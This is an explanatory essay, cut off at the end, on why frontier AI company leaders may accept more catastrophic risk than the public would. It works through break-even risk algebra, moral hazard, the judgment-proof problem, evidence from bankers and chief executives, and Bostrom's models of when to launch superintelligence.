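# How personal stakes and motivated thinking affect the risks technology leaders accept

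## How a leader's stakes and beliefs enter a decision about risk

Frontier AI companies are the few that build the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence systems. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. Their work carries catastrophic risk, the chance of harm ranging from very many deaths to human extinction. People could use AI to make a biological weapon, or a system's makers could lose control of it. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) argue in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that much of this danger could stem from a few company decisions, such as whether to start a large training run or release a model. The risk to everyone else therefore depends partly on how a few people weigh danger against gain.

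Those people acknowledge the danger. In 2023 the chief executives of all three companies signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war (quoted in Tan, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). Anthropic's president and two more of its co-founders also signed (Future of Life Institute, *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency Engagement*, 2025). In September 2026 Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic warned world leaders that the technology could outpace humanity's ability to control it (Compton and Lachter, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs warn AI could threaten humanity without safeguards*, 2026). Days earlier, Altman had written that development "should be slower than it otherwise could be" (ABC7 Los Angeles, *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*, 2026). Both companies kept competing. Amodei's proposed limits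 depend on the whole industry accepting them (Umoh, *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous*, 2026).

Some AI builders put the chance of catastrophe from their own technology at about one in ten. Almost nobody would accept such odds from a plane, a drug or a reactor, as Axios observed in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. One popular explanation is that the builders' warnings are advertising. David Krueger, an AI researcher whose testimony appears on openparliament.ca, rejects this because the worry is decades old and predates OpenAI and Anthropic. He thinks the chief executives are frightened and want something to defuse the race, but mostly don't believe anything can. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press and express fear in private, according to Axios' *Anthropic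 insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). That is one former employee's account of private talk, though two senior safety researchers still at the company publicly agreed that developers believe extinction is possible.

Even if a leader's fear is sincere, it doesn't explain the choice, because a person can believe in a danger and still accept it. The people whose choices matter most here are founders, chief executives, controlling shareholders and the senior researchers who have a say over what a company builds. Some simple algebra helps separate the reasons one of them might accept more risk than the public would.

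### The highest risk worth taking

A leader can go ahead with a project or leave it alone. If the project succeeds, the leader gains an amount g. If it ends in disaster, the leader loses an amount l. Both amounts measure the change from leaving the project alone, and p is the probability of disaster. Success then has probability 1 − p, and going ahead pays on average when

(1 − p)g > pl.

Multiplying out gives g − pg > pl, so g > p(g + l). Dividing by g + l gives the highest probability of disaster at which the project is still worthwhile:

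p* = g/(g + l).

If a project gains 10 when it succeeds and loses 90 when it fails, the break-even risk of failure, p*, is 10/(10 + 90), or 10%. At that risk the expected gain (0.9 × 10) and the expected loss (0.1 × 90) are both 9, so the leader has no reason to prefer either course. At a 5% risk the project gains 5 on average, and at 20% it loses 10. Doubling both the gain and the loss doesn't change p*, because p* depends only on their ratio.

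Doctors have used the same rule for decades. In *The threshold model revisited*, Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) give its classic form, in which a doctor should treat once the probability of disease exceeds 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the benefit of treating a sick patient and H is the harm of treating a healthy one. With g for B and l for H, treatment is worth giving when its chance of doing good exceeds l/(g + l), which is the formula above written in terms of the chance of success. They also add a term for how much the patient minds the harms of treatment compared with those of the disease, so two patients with the same odds can reasonably choose differently.

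A person's risk tolerance is the highest probability of a bad outcome that he or she will accept for a given gain. For someone who simply weighs averages, it equals p*. A risk threshold is a stated level of risk above which an activity may not go ahead, regardless of who is in charge or how keen they are. American aviation rules, for example, limit the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing to one in a billion per flight-hour. Writers use these terms differently. Koessler and colleagues list "risk tolerance" as another name for a threshold, and *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) defines risk tolerance as the total risk that society will accept from AI. Distinguishing tolerance from thresholds is useful because a leader's private tolerance can be well above any threshold that the public would set.

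Society also has a maximum acceptable risk, p*, though people disagree on its value. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) models a benevolent planner who chooses on humanity's behalf between faster growth and safety from extinction. With a realistic degree of risk aversion, the planner may prefer not to develop transformative AI unless the extinction risk can be brought to zero. The result reverses if human welfare can rise without limit as wealth grows, because a large enough benefit then justifies almost any risk. So even a leader who cares only about the public good has to make a difficult judgment about how good the best outcome could be.

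### Where a leader's answer can depart from society's

**Private gains and losses.** A personal stake is what the decision-maker privately gains or loses from the outcome: money, status, power, years of life. Keep society's figures at 10 and 90, but suppose the project would also bring its leader a fortune and a place in history, raising the leader's own gain to 60 while the loss stays at 90. The leader's p* is then 60/150, or 40%, four times society's. A leader can have a higher p* than society and still care about other people. AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022) describes someone who must deploy a huge new model or try to call the project off, and who thinks there is a 1% chance that this model is the dangerous one. This person values humanity's future a great deal, but less than ten times as much as a career. Even at ten times, p* would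 be 1/11, or about 9%, far above the 1% risk. This is closely related to moral hazard (taking more risk because someone else bears part of the loss), since most of the harm from extinction falls on others.

**The estimate of p.** A leader may share society's p* of 10% and still go ahead at a true risk of 20% because he or she believes the risk is 5%. Optimism bias, overconfidence and motivated reasoning could each produce this error. Optimism bias is expecting better outcomes than the evidence supports. Overconfidence is overrating one's own ability, one's rank among others or the precision of one's knowledge. A founder can be gloomy about AI in general and still be overconfident about his or her own company's ability to make it safe. Motivated reasoning is reaching a conclusion partly because one wants it to be true. These biases can also lead a leader to overestimate the gain, g. *CEO Overconfidence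 and Corporate Investment* (Malmendier and Tate, 2004) models an overconfident chief executive as multiplying the true return on an investment by 1 + Δ. If Δ is 50%, the gain of 10 looks like 15, and the apparent p* rises from 10% to about 14% even if the leader estimates p correctly.

Two people can agree on g, l and p and still choose differently because one of them minds losing more. Loss aversion means weighing a loss more heavily than a gain of the same size. If the loss has a weight k, the formula becomes g/(g + kl). With k = 2, p* falls from 10% to about 5%. With k = ½, for someone who weighs a loss less than an equal gain, it rises to about 18%. Loss aversion can also encourage risk-taking. A leader who regards the lead over rivals as already won will count falling behind as a loss, and may gamble to avoid it. *Behavioral Corporate Finance* (Malmendier, 2018) includes loss aversion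 among the biases that researchers have found in corporate leaders, so it would be wrong to assume that executives are indifferent to losses.

**Selection.** The people who reach the top may differ from everyone else in any of these respects. *Behavioral Corporate Finance* (Guenzel and Malmendier, 2020) describes a model by Goel and Thakor in which a sensible board unintentionally promotes overconfident managers. The board can see how past projects turned out but not how risky they were, so it picks the manager with the best result. If there are ten cautious managers who each earn a steady 5, and ten overconfident ones who each take a gamble with equal odds of gaining 20 or losing 10, both groups earn 5 on average. But the best result will almost certainly belong to an overconfident manager whose gamble succeeded.

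Boards may also choose overconfident chief executives on purpose. A little overconfidence offsets the caution that would otherwise lead managers to invest too little, and Guenzel and Malmendier cite evidence that firms with overconfident chief executives innovate more. This can benefit shareholders, who can lose no more than their investment, but there is no such limit on what people outside the firm can lose.

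People also choose whether to seek leadership roles. *Measuring Human Leadership Skills with Artificially Intelligent Agents* (2025) measured overconfidence by comparing how participants rated their performance against their peers' with the actual results. Overconfidence had a correlation of 0.27 with willingness to lead a human team. This tendency is real but weak, accounting for about 7% of the variation between people.

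Competition can favor companies that underestimate risk, even where no individual is unusual. Suppose five companies would each accept a 5% risk, the true risk is 10%, and their honest estimates are 3%, 8%, 10%, 12% and 17%. The estimates are right on average, but only the company that estimated 3% goes ahead, and everyone bears the 10% risk. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, likens this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize. By the same logic, the company willing to build the most powerful AI fastest probably underestimates the risk most. Purely altruistic developers would also face this problem, since each additional one who acts alone adds another chance of a well-meant mistake.

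No study has measured any of these traits in the leaders of frontier AI companies. Trout, who works for a company called Artificial Intelligence Underwriting and argues for compulsory insurance, cites research on founders in general to support the claim that AI founders are optimistic and overconfident. The inference is reasonable, but someone who starts an AI company because they fear AI may not resemble a typical founder.

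### Self-interest and bias

The leader with a private p* of 40% who knows that the true risk is 20% and goes ahead has made no error. A leader with society's p* of 10% who goes ahead because they believe the same 20% risk is only 5% is mistaken, and would stop on learning the truth. The two look the same from outside, because each runs a project with a 20% chance of disaster and can sincerely say that it is worth the risk.

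Self-interest and bias call for different remedies. Better information will not move a self-interested leader, who already has it, but changing the payoffs might, by making the leader pay for harm or share the gains. A biased leader's payoffs are not the problem. Malmendier and Tate stress that a manager whose incentives match the shareholders' perfectly may still invest badly out of overconfidence, believing that this serves them. They suggest a more active board or limits on the use of company cash. Malmendier thinks that simply explaining the bias to the person who has it is unlikely to work, because ignorance did not cause it. Experience does not reliably help either. Guenzel and Malmendier note that the biggest corporate decisions are rare and their results hard to interpret, and that people credit successes to themselves and attribute failures to luck. A decision that risks extinction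 offers even less to learn from, since nobody would be left to study the failure.

To separate leaders' beliefs from their stakes, Malmendier and Tate looked at what chief executives at 477 large American companies did with their own money from 1980 to 1994. A chief executive's pay and career already depend on one firm, so a prudent one should cash in stock options fairly early once the price is high enough. The researchers classed those who kept holding their options as overconfident. On average, holding on did not earn these executives significantly more than the stock market as a whole would have, which counts against the rival explanation that they had inside knowledge.

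Inferring a founder's beliefs from their personal exposure to a risk works poorly for AI catastrophe. Founders can protect themselves from bankruptcy by selling shares, but they have no way to protect themselves from extinction. Even resigning wouldn't help if rivals carried on. Staying exposed is therefore weak evidence of what they believe.

The race makes a leader's stakes and beliefs even harder to separate, because a leader with accurate beliefs can still gain by acting recklessly. Suppose a rival will deploy an equally dangerous system if the leader holds back. Going first is worth (1 − p)g − pl. Holding back is worth −pl, since the same disaster is just as likely and the rival takes the prize. The difference is (1 − p)g, which is positive at any risk short of certainty. The loss cancels out, so p*, the highest risk worth accepting, rises to 100%. Tan derives a fuller version of this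 result and finds that a larger shared catastrophe does not deter the racers. The result depends heavily on the assumptions that the winner takes nearly everything and that the rival's move is fixed. Tan acknowledges a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which mutual restraint can hold if the players choose before the race begins and fear disaster more than they value being first.

Motivated reasoning also makes stakes and beliefs hard to separate, because the personal stake causes the false belief. A leader with a lot to gain may come to think the danger is small, so the same stake raises p* and lowers the believed p. Changing the leader's payoffs could then improve the leader's beliefs as well. Another safeguard is to set the acceptable level of risk before anyone knows what a particular decision is worth. Koessler and colleagues list preventing motivated reasoning among the arguments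 for risk thresholds.

### Accepting a risk and imposing one

The formula leaves out who bears the loss. Few people would object to a mountaineer accepting a 2% chance of death to reach a summit. Taking a stranger along without consent is different, even if the risk is the same and the stranger would also find the view worth it. A leader's willingness to stake his or her own life on AI at a 10% risk reflects personal taste and doesn't show what eight billion other people would agree to.

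Koessler and colleagues acknowledge that numerical limits rely on the principle of utility, which weighs total harms against total benefits, and that there are other tests of whether a risk is acceptable. One is whether the people affected have consented. People can refuse a drug or choose not to fly, but they can't opt out of a technology that might kill everyone. This is why the computer scientist Stuart Russell says the present arrangement lets private companies "play Russian roulette with every human being on earth" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). His objection would apply even if every chief executive had estimated p correctly and wanted nothing for themselves.

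## When gains are private and losses are shared

The term moral hazard comes from insurance. A driver whose insurer pays for every dent has less reason to park carefully.

Moral hazard can greatly increase the risk a leader will accept. The project described earlier gains society 10 if it succeeds and costs society 90 if it fails, so society's highest acceptable risk of failure, p*, is 10%. Suppose the leader keeps 4 of the gain and bears 1 of the loss. The leader's p* is then 4/(4 + 1), or 80%. At a 50% risk of failure, the leader expects to gain 1.5, while society, including the leader, expects to lose 40.

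The imbalance between the two shares drives this result. If the leader receives a fraction a of the gain g and bears a fraction b of the loss l, the break-even odds of disaster are

p*/(1 − p*) = (a/b) × (g/l).

Society stands to gain 10 or lose 90, so it would accept odds of failure up to 10 to 90, or 1 to 9. The leader receives 40% of the gain and bears one-ninetieth of the loss. The first share is 36 times the second, so the leader would accept odds 36 times as high, or 4 to 1. A completely selfish person who received 1% of the gain and bore 1% of the loss would stop at a 10% chance of failure, as society would. Cutting a leader's profits to a tenth therefore doesn't change the risk the leader would accept if the leader's losses also fall to a tenth. A leader who keeps 4 of the 10 would return to the 10% limit only by bearing 36 of the 90.

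### How losses end up with other people

Those figures are invented, but the law creates such imbalances on purpose. A shareholder in a limited company can lose only the money he or she put in, so if the company owes more than it owns, its creditors are not fully repaid. Jensen and Meckling (1976) give a good reason for this rule. Without it, every shareholder would have to keep watch on the company's debts and the other shareholders' wealth. Paying lenders a little more interest to carry the risk is probably much cheaper, but whoever carries it no longer chooses how large it is.

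Jensen and Meckling argue that nobody runs a giant company on $10,000 of their own money and $100 million of borrowed money because no lender would agree to it. Such an owner would chase projects with huge payoffs and very little chance of success. If a project succeeded, the owner would keep most of the gains, and if it failed, the creditors would bear most of the losses. Jensen and Meckling compare this to playing poker with borrowed money when the player can lose only a small stake of his own.

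Suppose a company owes its lenders 80 and must choose between two projects. One pays 100 for certain. The other pays 180 or nothing with equal odds, which averages 90, so it is worse by 10. But the owner keeps whatever remains after the lenders are paid. That is 20 from the certain project, and an even chance of 100, or 50 on average, from the gamble. If the owner chooses the gamble, the lenders' expected payment falls from 80 to 40. In Jensen and Meckling's algebra, the owner's gain equals the lenders' loss minus the value destroyed, here 40 − 10 = 30.

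They also describe the owner's position as an option, a right to buy something at a fixed price with no duty to do so. The owner in effect has the right to buy the company back from its lenders for 80, and walks away if it turns out to be worth less. Because the option's value can't fall below zero, wider swings in the company's value make the option worth more.

Stock options also give executives a share of the gains without a share of the losses. An executive who can buy shares at $100 makes $50 a share if the price reaches $150, and nothing if it stays at $100 or drops to $50. A gamble with equal odds of $150 and $50 leaves shareholders no better off on average than a steady price of $100, but it is worth an average of $25 a share to the executive, who would make nothing from the steady price.

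Much of Jensen and Meckling's argument concerns how lenders can protect themselves. A lender who foresees the gamble will pay less for the company's bonds or insist on terms that restrict dividends and further borrowing. The owner then bears the cost of the lenders' distrust, and so has a reason to accept restraints. Managers may also be more careful than shareholders, because a manager whose skills suit only one company loses a great deal if creditors take it over. People outside the company, such as those who might die in a pandemic that began with an AI-designed virus, lack the lenders' bargaining power because they haven't lent the company money.

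### Damages that nobody can pay

Strangers can sue, but a lawsuit can take only what whoever caused the harm owns. The Harvard economist Shavell (1986) examines the consequences in *The Judgment Proof Problem*. A person with assets of $30,000 loses $30,000 whether they cause $30,000 of harm or $100,000, and so has no financial reason to care about the difference. The same applies to companies. Shavell's example is an electricity company with assets of $100 million that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars of damage.

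Suppose the plant would bring in $20 million if all goes well, and an accident would do $5 billion of harm. The company can lose at most its $100 million, so its p*, the chance of an accident at which it would break even, is 20/120, or about 17%. Counting the full harm, p* is 20/5,020, or about 0.4%. If the chance of an accident is between these two figures, the company may build a plant that it shouldn't.

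After building it, the company may also spend too little on safety. A measure that costs $1 million and lowers the chance of an accident by a tenth of a percentage point prevents $5 million of expected harm but saves the company only $100,000. A company that considers only its own costs won't pay for it. In Shavell's model, an injurer with very few assets takes no care under strict liability, the rule that whoever causes an accident pays for it. Above that level of assets, care increases with wealth. The condition for getting both decisions right, restated in Shavell (2005), is that the injurer's assets at least match the harm. The 2005 model covers individuals, but Shavell expects many of its conclusions to hold for companies.

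Under a negligence rule, a company that took proper care owes nothing for the harm it causes, so even a company with too little money to cover that harm may take proper care to escape liability. This depends on a court being able to say what proper care is, which is harder for a new technology. The rule also lets a careful company run a dangerous activity without paying for the accidents that still happen.

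The injurer usually won't buy enough insurance to close the gap either. If the person with $30,000 buys full cover for $100,000, seven-tenths of the premium goes towards losses they would never have had to pay. Shavell shows that someone who considers only the average outcome will buy no cover at all. This is part of the economic case for making such insurance compulsory.

### What bankers and chief executives did

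These arguments predict that people take more risk when they have less to lose. This is hard to test because reckless people may seek out jobs that protect them from losses, and boards that want risk may design pay to encourage it. A convincing study needs people whose exposure to losses changed for reasons unrelated to their own or their board's appetite for risk.

Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran (2021), in *For Richer, for Poorer*, studied New England bankers whose exposure to losses depended on when they had married. State laws kept a wife's property out of reach of her husband's creditors, but only if the couple married after the law took effect. Between 1867 and 1880, two men doing the same job could therefore lose very different amounts if their banks failed.

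Banks whose managers had married after a law that reduced their liability borrowed more relative to their capital, were slower to admit losses, and made more risky and fraudulent loans. They also lost more capital and deposits in the Long Depression of 1873 to 1878. Koudijs and colleagues found the largest effects among the bankers whose liability had fallen the most. That pattern is hard to explain by age, although bankers who married later may have been younger, and youth alone could have made them bolder.

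This is the field evidence closest to the worry about AI leaders, because part of the loss fell on depositors who had no say in the lending. The laws changed what a banker stood to lose but not what he knew about his borrowers, so the extra risk probably came from his stake rather than an honest mistake about the odds. Having money at stake seems to have made bankers in New England more prudent, but it doesn't guarantee prudence, since some bankers lost fortunes of their own in 2008.

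Stock options are a more recent test, and in theory they could make executives take more risk or less. The executive with options to buy shares at $100 gains from wider swings while the share price is near $100. If the price has risen to $200, a gamble with equal odds of $250 and $150 pays $150 or $50 a share. That averages $100, the same as a steady price pays, so the gamble puts half the executive's paper gain at risk for no average benefit. An executive who dislikes risk will avoid it. The economist Stephen Ross called this the magnification effect, because options magnify the executive's exposure to the share price.

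Shue and Townsend (2017), in *How Do Quasi-Random Option Grants Affect CEO Risk-Taking?*, measured the net effect of option grants on risk-taking by chief executives of companies in the S&P 1500, an index of American firms, from 1992 to 2010. Boards often set option pay for about two years at a time. Under one common plan, the executive received options of the same value each year, then usually a larger grant when the next plan began. Shue and Townsend predicted the timing of each increase from the length of the previous plan, so if plans had started in 1990 and 1992, they expected the next in 1994. They used the predicted date so that an executive who renegotiated early, perhaps because the company was about to take more risk, couldn't distort the result. Grants rose by about 15% in the predicted years.

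They also compared these executives with others who received a fixed number of options each year. When share prices rose across an industry, new grants of a fixed number of options became more valuable, but grants of a fixed value did not. No single executive could control these industry-wide price rises.

The two methods gave similar results. A 10% increase in new options raised the volatility of the company's shares, meaning how widely the price swings, by 2.8% to 4.2%. For a typical company, that would raise annual volatility from about 29% to about 30%. Extra borrowing accounted for nearly half of the increase, while any change in investment was too small to distinguish from zero. Risk didn't rise in years when a new plan was due but option pay didn't increase, which makes it unlikely that the effect came from new products or other events that coincided with new plans.

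Options encourage risk on balance, but the effect is modest. By the end of the 1990s, options had grown to about half of chief executives' pay at the largest American companies. Yet Shue and Townsend note that volatility and borrowing among large public companies stayed roughly level over the period they studied, so something else may have made companies more cautious. The effect of options looked about twice as large in finance and high technology, where executives may have more ways to take risks besides borrowing, but the sample was too small to be sure of that difference.

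Extra borrowing is also far less serious than a catastrophe. A more volatile share price mainly hurts the company's own investors and lenders, many of whom can sell or diversify. The study shows that executives respond to lopsided pay when the harm is financial, but it can't show that they would respond as readily if the harm were deaths.

### When a fortune makes people careful

New options had three to five times as much effect on risk when they made up a large share of an executive's total options. Executives who already held many options responded less. This fits the magnification effect and a study by Martin, Gomez-Mejia and Wiseman, summarized in the trade magazine Chief Executive's *Stock Market’s Rise May Be Producing Crop of Very Cautious CEOs*. They found that executives tend to take large risks when they start collecting options, and become preoccupied with protecting their wealth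 once the options have gained value. Many executives hold valuable old options while receiving new ones. For them, the hope of further gains still encouraged risk, though less strongly.

One explanation is loss aversion, since an executive with a paper fortune has something to lose. Benischke, Martin and Glaser (2018), in *CEO equity risk bearing and strategic risk taking*, tested whether this caution depends on personality. They followed 158 people who became chief executives of American manufacturers in 2004 or 2005, for up to nine years each. Because few chief executives will fill in a long personality questionnaire, the researchers had postgraduates in clinical psychology rate each one from a dossier of interviews, videos and an average of 25 conference calls. They measured risk-taking as the sum of a company's long-term debt, research spending and capital spending.

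In most of the study's models, option wealth had almost no average effect on risk-taking. Chief executives with more option wealth took fewer risks, as loss aversion predicts, if they scored high on conscientiousness or low on extraversion or openness to new experience. More option wealth went with more risk-taking among those who were highly extraverted, very open or less conscientious, so the same pay package could make some leaders more cautious and others less so.

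Two details weaken the finding. Ratings of conscientiousness and extraversion had a correlation of 0.89, so executives who scored high on one usually scored high on the other. That makes it very hard to separate the effects of the two traits, which are supposed to be opposite. Also, a measure that adds up dollars of debt and spending largely reflects company size, which the researchers could adjust for only statistically. The evidence that personality changes the response to pay is suggestive, but it is not a sound basis for predicting what a particular founder will do.

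Some of the difference in how much risk leaders accept probably has nothing to do with pay. In *CEO Personal Investment Decisions and Firm Risk*, Cen and Doukas (2017) looked at how chief executives invested their deferred pay, the part of their earnings they would collect later. Those who chose more volatile investments led riskier companies. This is a correlation, and riskier companies may simply hire bolder people. Either way, fixing such a leader's incentives would leave some of their appetite for risk in place.

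Someone whose fortune consists of shares in an AI company can also face a conflict between protecting that wealth and protecting the public. A cautious manufacturer might borrow less or postpone a factory. But an AI company that slows down could lose customers, staff and investors to a rival, and its shares could fall long before any catastrophe.

### Choosing risks for other people

Everyone in the studies so far had private money at stake. A leader might also weigh other people's losses differently from their own, even with nothing to gain by it. Andersson, Holm and colleagues tested this in *Deciding for Others Reduces Loss Aversion* (2016), a large experiment with people drawn at random from the Danish population. Participants chose between gambles for real money, some for themselves and some for other people.

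When no gamble could lead to a loss, participants made the same choices for others as for themselves. This counts against the idea that people are generally reckless with other people's money. When losses were possible, those deciding for others took more risk. Andersson and colleagues interpret this to mean that loss aversion is partly an emotional reaction that is weaker when someone else will bear the loss.

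In the threshold formula, the weight on losses, k, would be lower for losses that other people bear. If someone gave his own losses double weight but other people's only single weight, p* for the project with a gain of 10 and a loss of 90 would be about 5% when the loss was his own and 10% when it fell on others. The experiment supports the direction of this change but doesn't establish its exact size.

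Whether that is a fault depends on whether loss aversion is a bias. If it is, people who decide for others are thinking more clearly, and the higher figure is the better one. If losses really do hurt people more than equal gains please them, a detached leader will accept more risk on their behalf than they want.

The stakes in such experiments are small, because researchers have to pay the winnings and can't take much from the losers. A difference found with ordinary sums may not grow in proportion, or even keep its direction, when the loss is human life. A leader who would also die in an AI catastrophe shares the loss. If emotion explains the Danish result, leaders' fear for their own lives might restore the caution that detachment removed. But a loss that seems remote may arouse little emotion in anyone. The experiment gives reason to suspect that leaders feel other people's losses less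 keenly than their own, but it provides no number that could be used in a calculation about extinction.

### When the leader dies too

A founder who goes bankrupt can start another company, whereas human extinction would kill the founder along with everyone else. Moral hazard remains even then, because the founder has only one life to lose. Their private loss is the same whether a project kills them alone or eight billion other people as well.

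This is the most extreme form of the judgment-proof problem, because the leader can lose only their own life while the disaster would kill eight billion people. The law can't make up the difference, since no one would be left to sue or to hear the case. Shavell suggests that the threat of prison can restrain people who have too little money to fear a lawsuit, but it adds no deterrent when the disaster would also kill the offender.

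Catastrophes that leave most people alive are much more like the case of the New England banks. Suppose an AI system helps someone start a pandemic that kills 100 million people. If the deaths fell evenly across the world, the leader would have about a one in 80 chance of dying. Even at $1 million per life, the damages would be $100 trillion, many times what any company could pay. The leader would probably survive but lose a company, a reputation and perhaps his or her freedom. The evidence on bankers and executives applies best to disasters like this, where the leader's loss is serious but far smaller than the total harm.

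Extinction changes the calculation because the leader's loss is no longer small. Suppose a leader has 40 years left to live, and success would be worth as much to them as ten years of life. Their purely selfish p* is then 10/(10 + 40), or 20%. For a member of the public who also has 40 years left, but to whom success would be worth five months of life, p* is about 1%. Both would lose the same 40 years, so the leader accepts about twenty times the risk only because they have far more to gain.

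With bankruptcy, by contrast, the leader tolerates a high risk mainly because they can lose so little, so the 80% in the earlier example is a poor guide to extinction. It also follows that anyone who expects AI to benefit ordinary people as much as its builders would see no gap between the leader's selfish choice and the public's.

The timing of a disaster can widen the gap again. AI Impacts argues that in many scenarios the danger would arrive decades after the decisions that caused it, so the decision-makers could enjoy the benefits first. Suppose the leader would collect the whole gain, still worth ten years of life, and any extinction would come 20 years later. The leader would then lose only the last 20 of their 40 remaining years, so going ahead would be worthwhile for them at any risk below 50% (10 > 20p). A younger person with 60 years left would lose 40 of them in the same disaster.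 If AI's dangers arrive within a few years, as many of its builders now expect, this effect mostly disappears.

The calculation so far assumes that the leader cares about nobody else, which is not true of most people. Even slight concern for others would close most of the gap if the leader multiplied it by the number of lives at stake. If the leader values a year of a stranger's life at one-billionth of a year of his or her own, eight billion people with 40 years left each add 320 years to the loss, while their five months each add about three years to the gain. The leader's p* in an immediate disaster then falls from 20% to less than 4%.

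People rarely multiply in this way. AI Impacts points out that few people give much of their wealth to poorer strangers who would benefit more from it. It also describes someone who can hire a human lawyer for $10,000 or use an AI lawyer for $100. This person believes that giving AI systems resources is gradually taking control away from humanity, and cares a great deal about this. But one more customer makes almost no difference, and hiring the human would cost $9,900 more. The person uses the AI lawyer, and so do millions of others who share the worry.

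That excuse is weaker for the head of a frontier AI company. One customer's contribution is negligible, while a decision to train or release the most capable model in the world could account for a large part of the danger. The leader can still argue that a rival would do it anyway.

A selfish leader would also need a very large private gain to risk extinction, and money may not provide one to someone who is already rich. Shue and Townsend mention that greater wealth might make an executive more willing to take risks with a company. Risking one's life is different, because a comfortable person has a good life to lose and gains little from a second fortune. If that fortune were worth only one year of life to a leader with 40 years left, the leader's p* in an immediate disaster would be 1/41, or about 2%. Leaving the race aside, a rich leader who knowingly accepts a 20% chance of extinction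 must expect something from AI that money can't already buy.

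## The hope of a much longer life as a reason to accept risk

Some people expect superintelligence to give them another century of life, which money can't buy. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every kind of thinking, and it might speed up medical research enough for doctors to cure most diseases and reverse ageing. Someone who believes this expects to die fairly soon if nobody builds superintelligence, so refusing to build it doesn't seem safe to them.

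The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who helped make human extinction a serious academic subject, made one of the most detailed attempts to calculate how much risk the hope of a much longer life would justify. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares building superintelligence to risky heart surgery on a patient who will otherwise die, and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette. The paper takes a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist, and the aim is to find what would be best for them as a group. It isn't a study of AI leaders, but the same calculations apply to a single life, so they also give the risk that a leader would accept if he or she mainly wanted to live longer.

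### Launching now or never

In Bostrom's simplest model, the only choices are to launch superintelligence today or never launch it. The average person alive has about 40 years left, because world life expectancy is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30. After a successful launch, medicine would hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At that rate, people would live another 1,400 years on average. A failed launch would kill everyone at once.

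If x is the chance of failure, launching raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any x below about 97%. The formula for the highest risk worth taking, p* = g/(g + l), gives the same answer. Success gains 1,360 years and failure loses 40, so p* is 1,360/1,400.

This result depends mainly on the size of the benefit. If superintelligence added only 20 years, p* would be 20/(20 + 40), or 33%. It would rise to 67% if life after the launch were also twice as good as life now.

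When the possible gain in lifespan is modest, age greatly affects how much risk a person would accept, because an older person has fewer years to lose. For a gain of 20 years, someone with 15 years left would accept a risk of death of up to 20/35, or 57%, while someone with 50 years left would accept up to 20/70, or 29%. For a life of 1,400 years, the two would accept risks of up to 99% and 96%, so age makes little difference.

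Bostrom has said that it would be highly misleading to conclude that a 97% risk is acceptable. His paper's label for such figures, "Acceptable AI-risk", could suggest this conclusion, but 97% is only the level of risk at which AI would stop raising average life expectancy. The model leaves out future generations and assumes that each extra year of life is worth as much as the one before. Bostrom writes that even the more elaborate models don't by themselves support any particular policy.

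### Launching now or later

A leader can usually wait, which gives researchers time to make the system safer, but some people die before the system arrives. Bostrom weighs these two effects in his next model. He assumes that everyone has a constant 2.5% chance of dying each year, or an average of 40 more years of life, and that safety work cuts the risk of catastrophe by a fixed proportion each year.

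Suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year. The first year of waiting lowers it by 5 percentage points. During that year 2.5% of people die, but half of them would have died in the launch anyway, so the loss from waiting is only about 1.25 points. Each further year of waiting lowers the risk by less. When the risk reaches about 19%, waiting another year would gain about 2 points and lose about as many, so it is time to launch. Reaching that level takes 9.4 years if the risk starts at 50%, but only eight months if it starts at 20%.

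Ignoring discounting, the risk at which waiting stops being worthwhile is

(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r),

where m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch, m₁ is the rate after it, and r is the speed at which safety work reduces the risk. A cut of a tenth each year corresponds to an r of about 10.5%.

Fast and slow progress in safety work can both favour an early launch. If safety work halves a 50% risk each year, the best wait is 3.9 years, because most of the risk is soon removed. If safety work achieves nothing, waiting has no benefit, so launching at once maximizes life expectancy even at a 95% risk, as in the now-or-never choice.

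These results assume that people care as much about a year of life eight centuries from now as about next year. With a discount rate of 3% a year, 1,400 years of expected life count as only about 33, and 40 years count as about 18. The highest acceptable risk in the now-or-never choice then falls from 97% to 44%. If waiting is possible and the risk starts at 20%, the best delay grows from eight months to 2.6 years. But discounting can shorten the best delay if life after the launch would be much better than life now, because an impatient person doesn't want to wait for it.

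Extra years may also be worth less to people who already have many. As Bostrom notes, few people would accept a coin toss that would either double their remaining life or kill them. He represents this by raising years of life to the power 0.74, a figure derived from studies in health economics. Doubling a life makes it worth 1.67 times as much, so an even chance of a doubled life is worth less than the life the person already has. This adjustment alone lowers the 97% limit only to about 93%, because a life 35 times as long is still worth about 14 times as much. But nobody has lived for centuries, so applying preferences about ordinary lifespans to 1,400 years is a guess. If people would value a life of 1,400 years only twice as much as one of 40, the limit would be 50%.

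Bostrom also combines these adjustments, assuming a 3% discount rate, life twice as good after the launch, and diminishing value. If the risk that the launch kills everyone starts at 50% or more and safety work cuts it by a tenth each year, the best time to launch is when that risk has fallen to about 21%.

A further model allows for the possibility that researchers may learn most once they have the finished system to study. In one scenario, the system already exists, and safety work goes very quickly for under four months, fairly quickly for another year, and slowly after that. The best pause is 1.3 years if the risk starts at 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years if it starts at 80%. Bostrom sums up the advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning develop the technology quickly, then pause before releasing it fully. The value of testing during the pause depends on whether the people in charge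 are willing to change their plans if the results are bad.

### What a middle-aged leader has to gain by waiting

Real death rates rise steeply with age. In rich countries, very roughly 0.2% of 40-year-olds, 0.6% of 55-year-olds and 3% of 75-year-olds die within a year, though the exact figures depend on country and sex.

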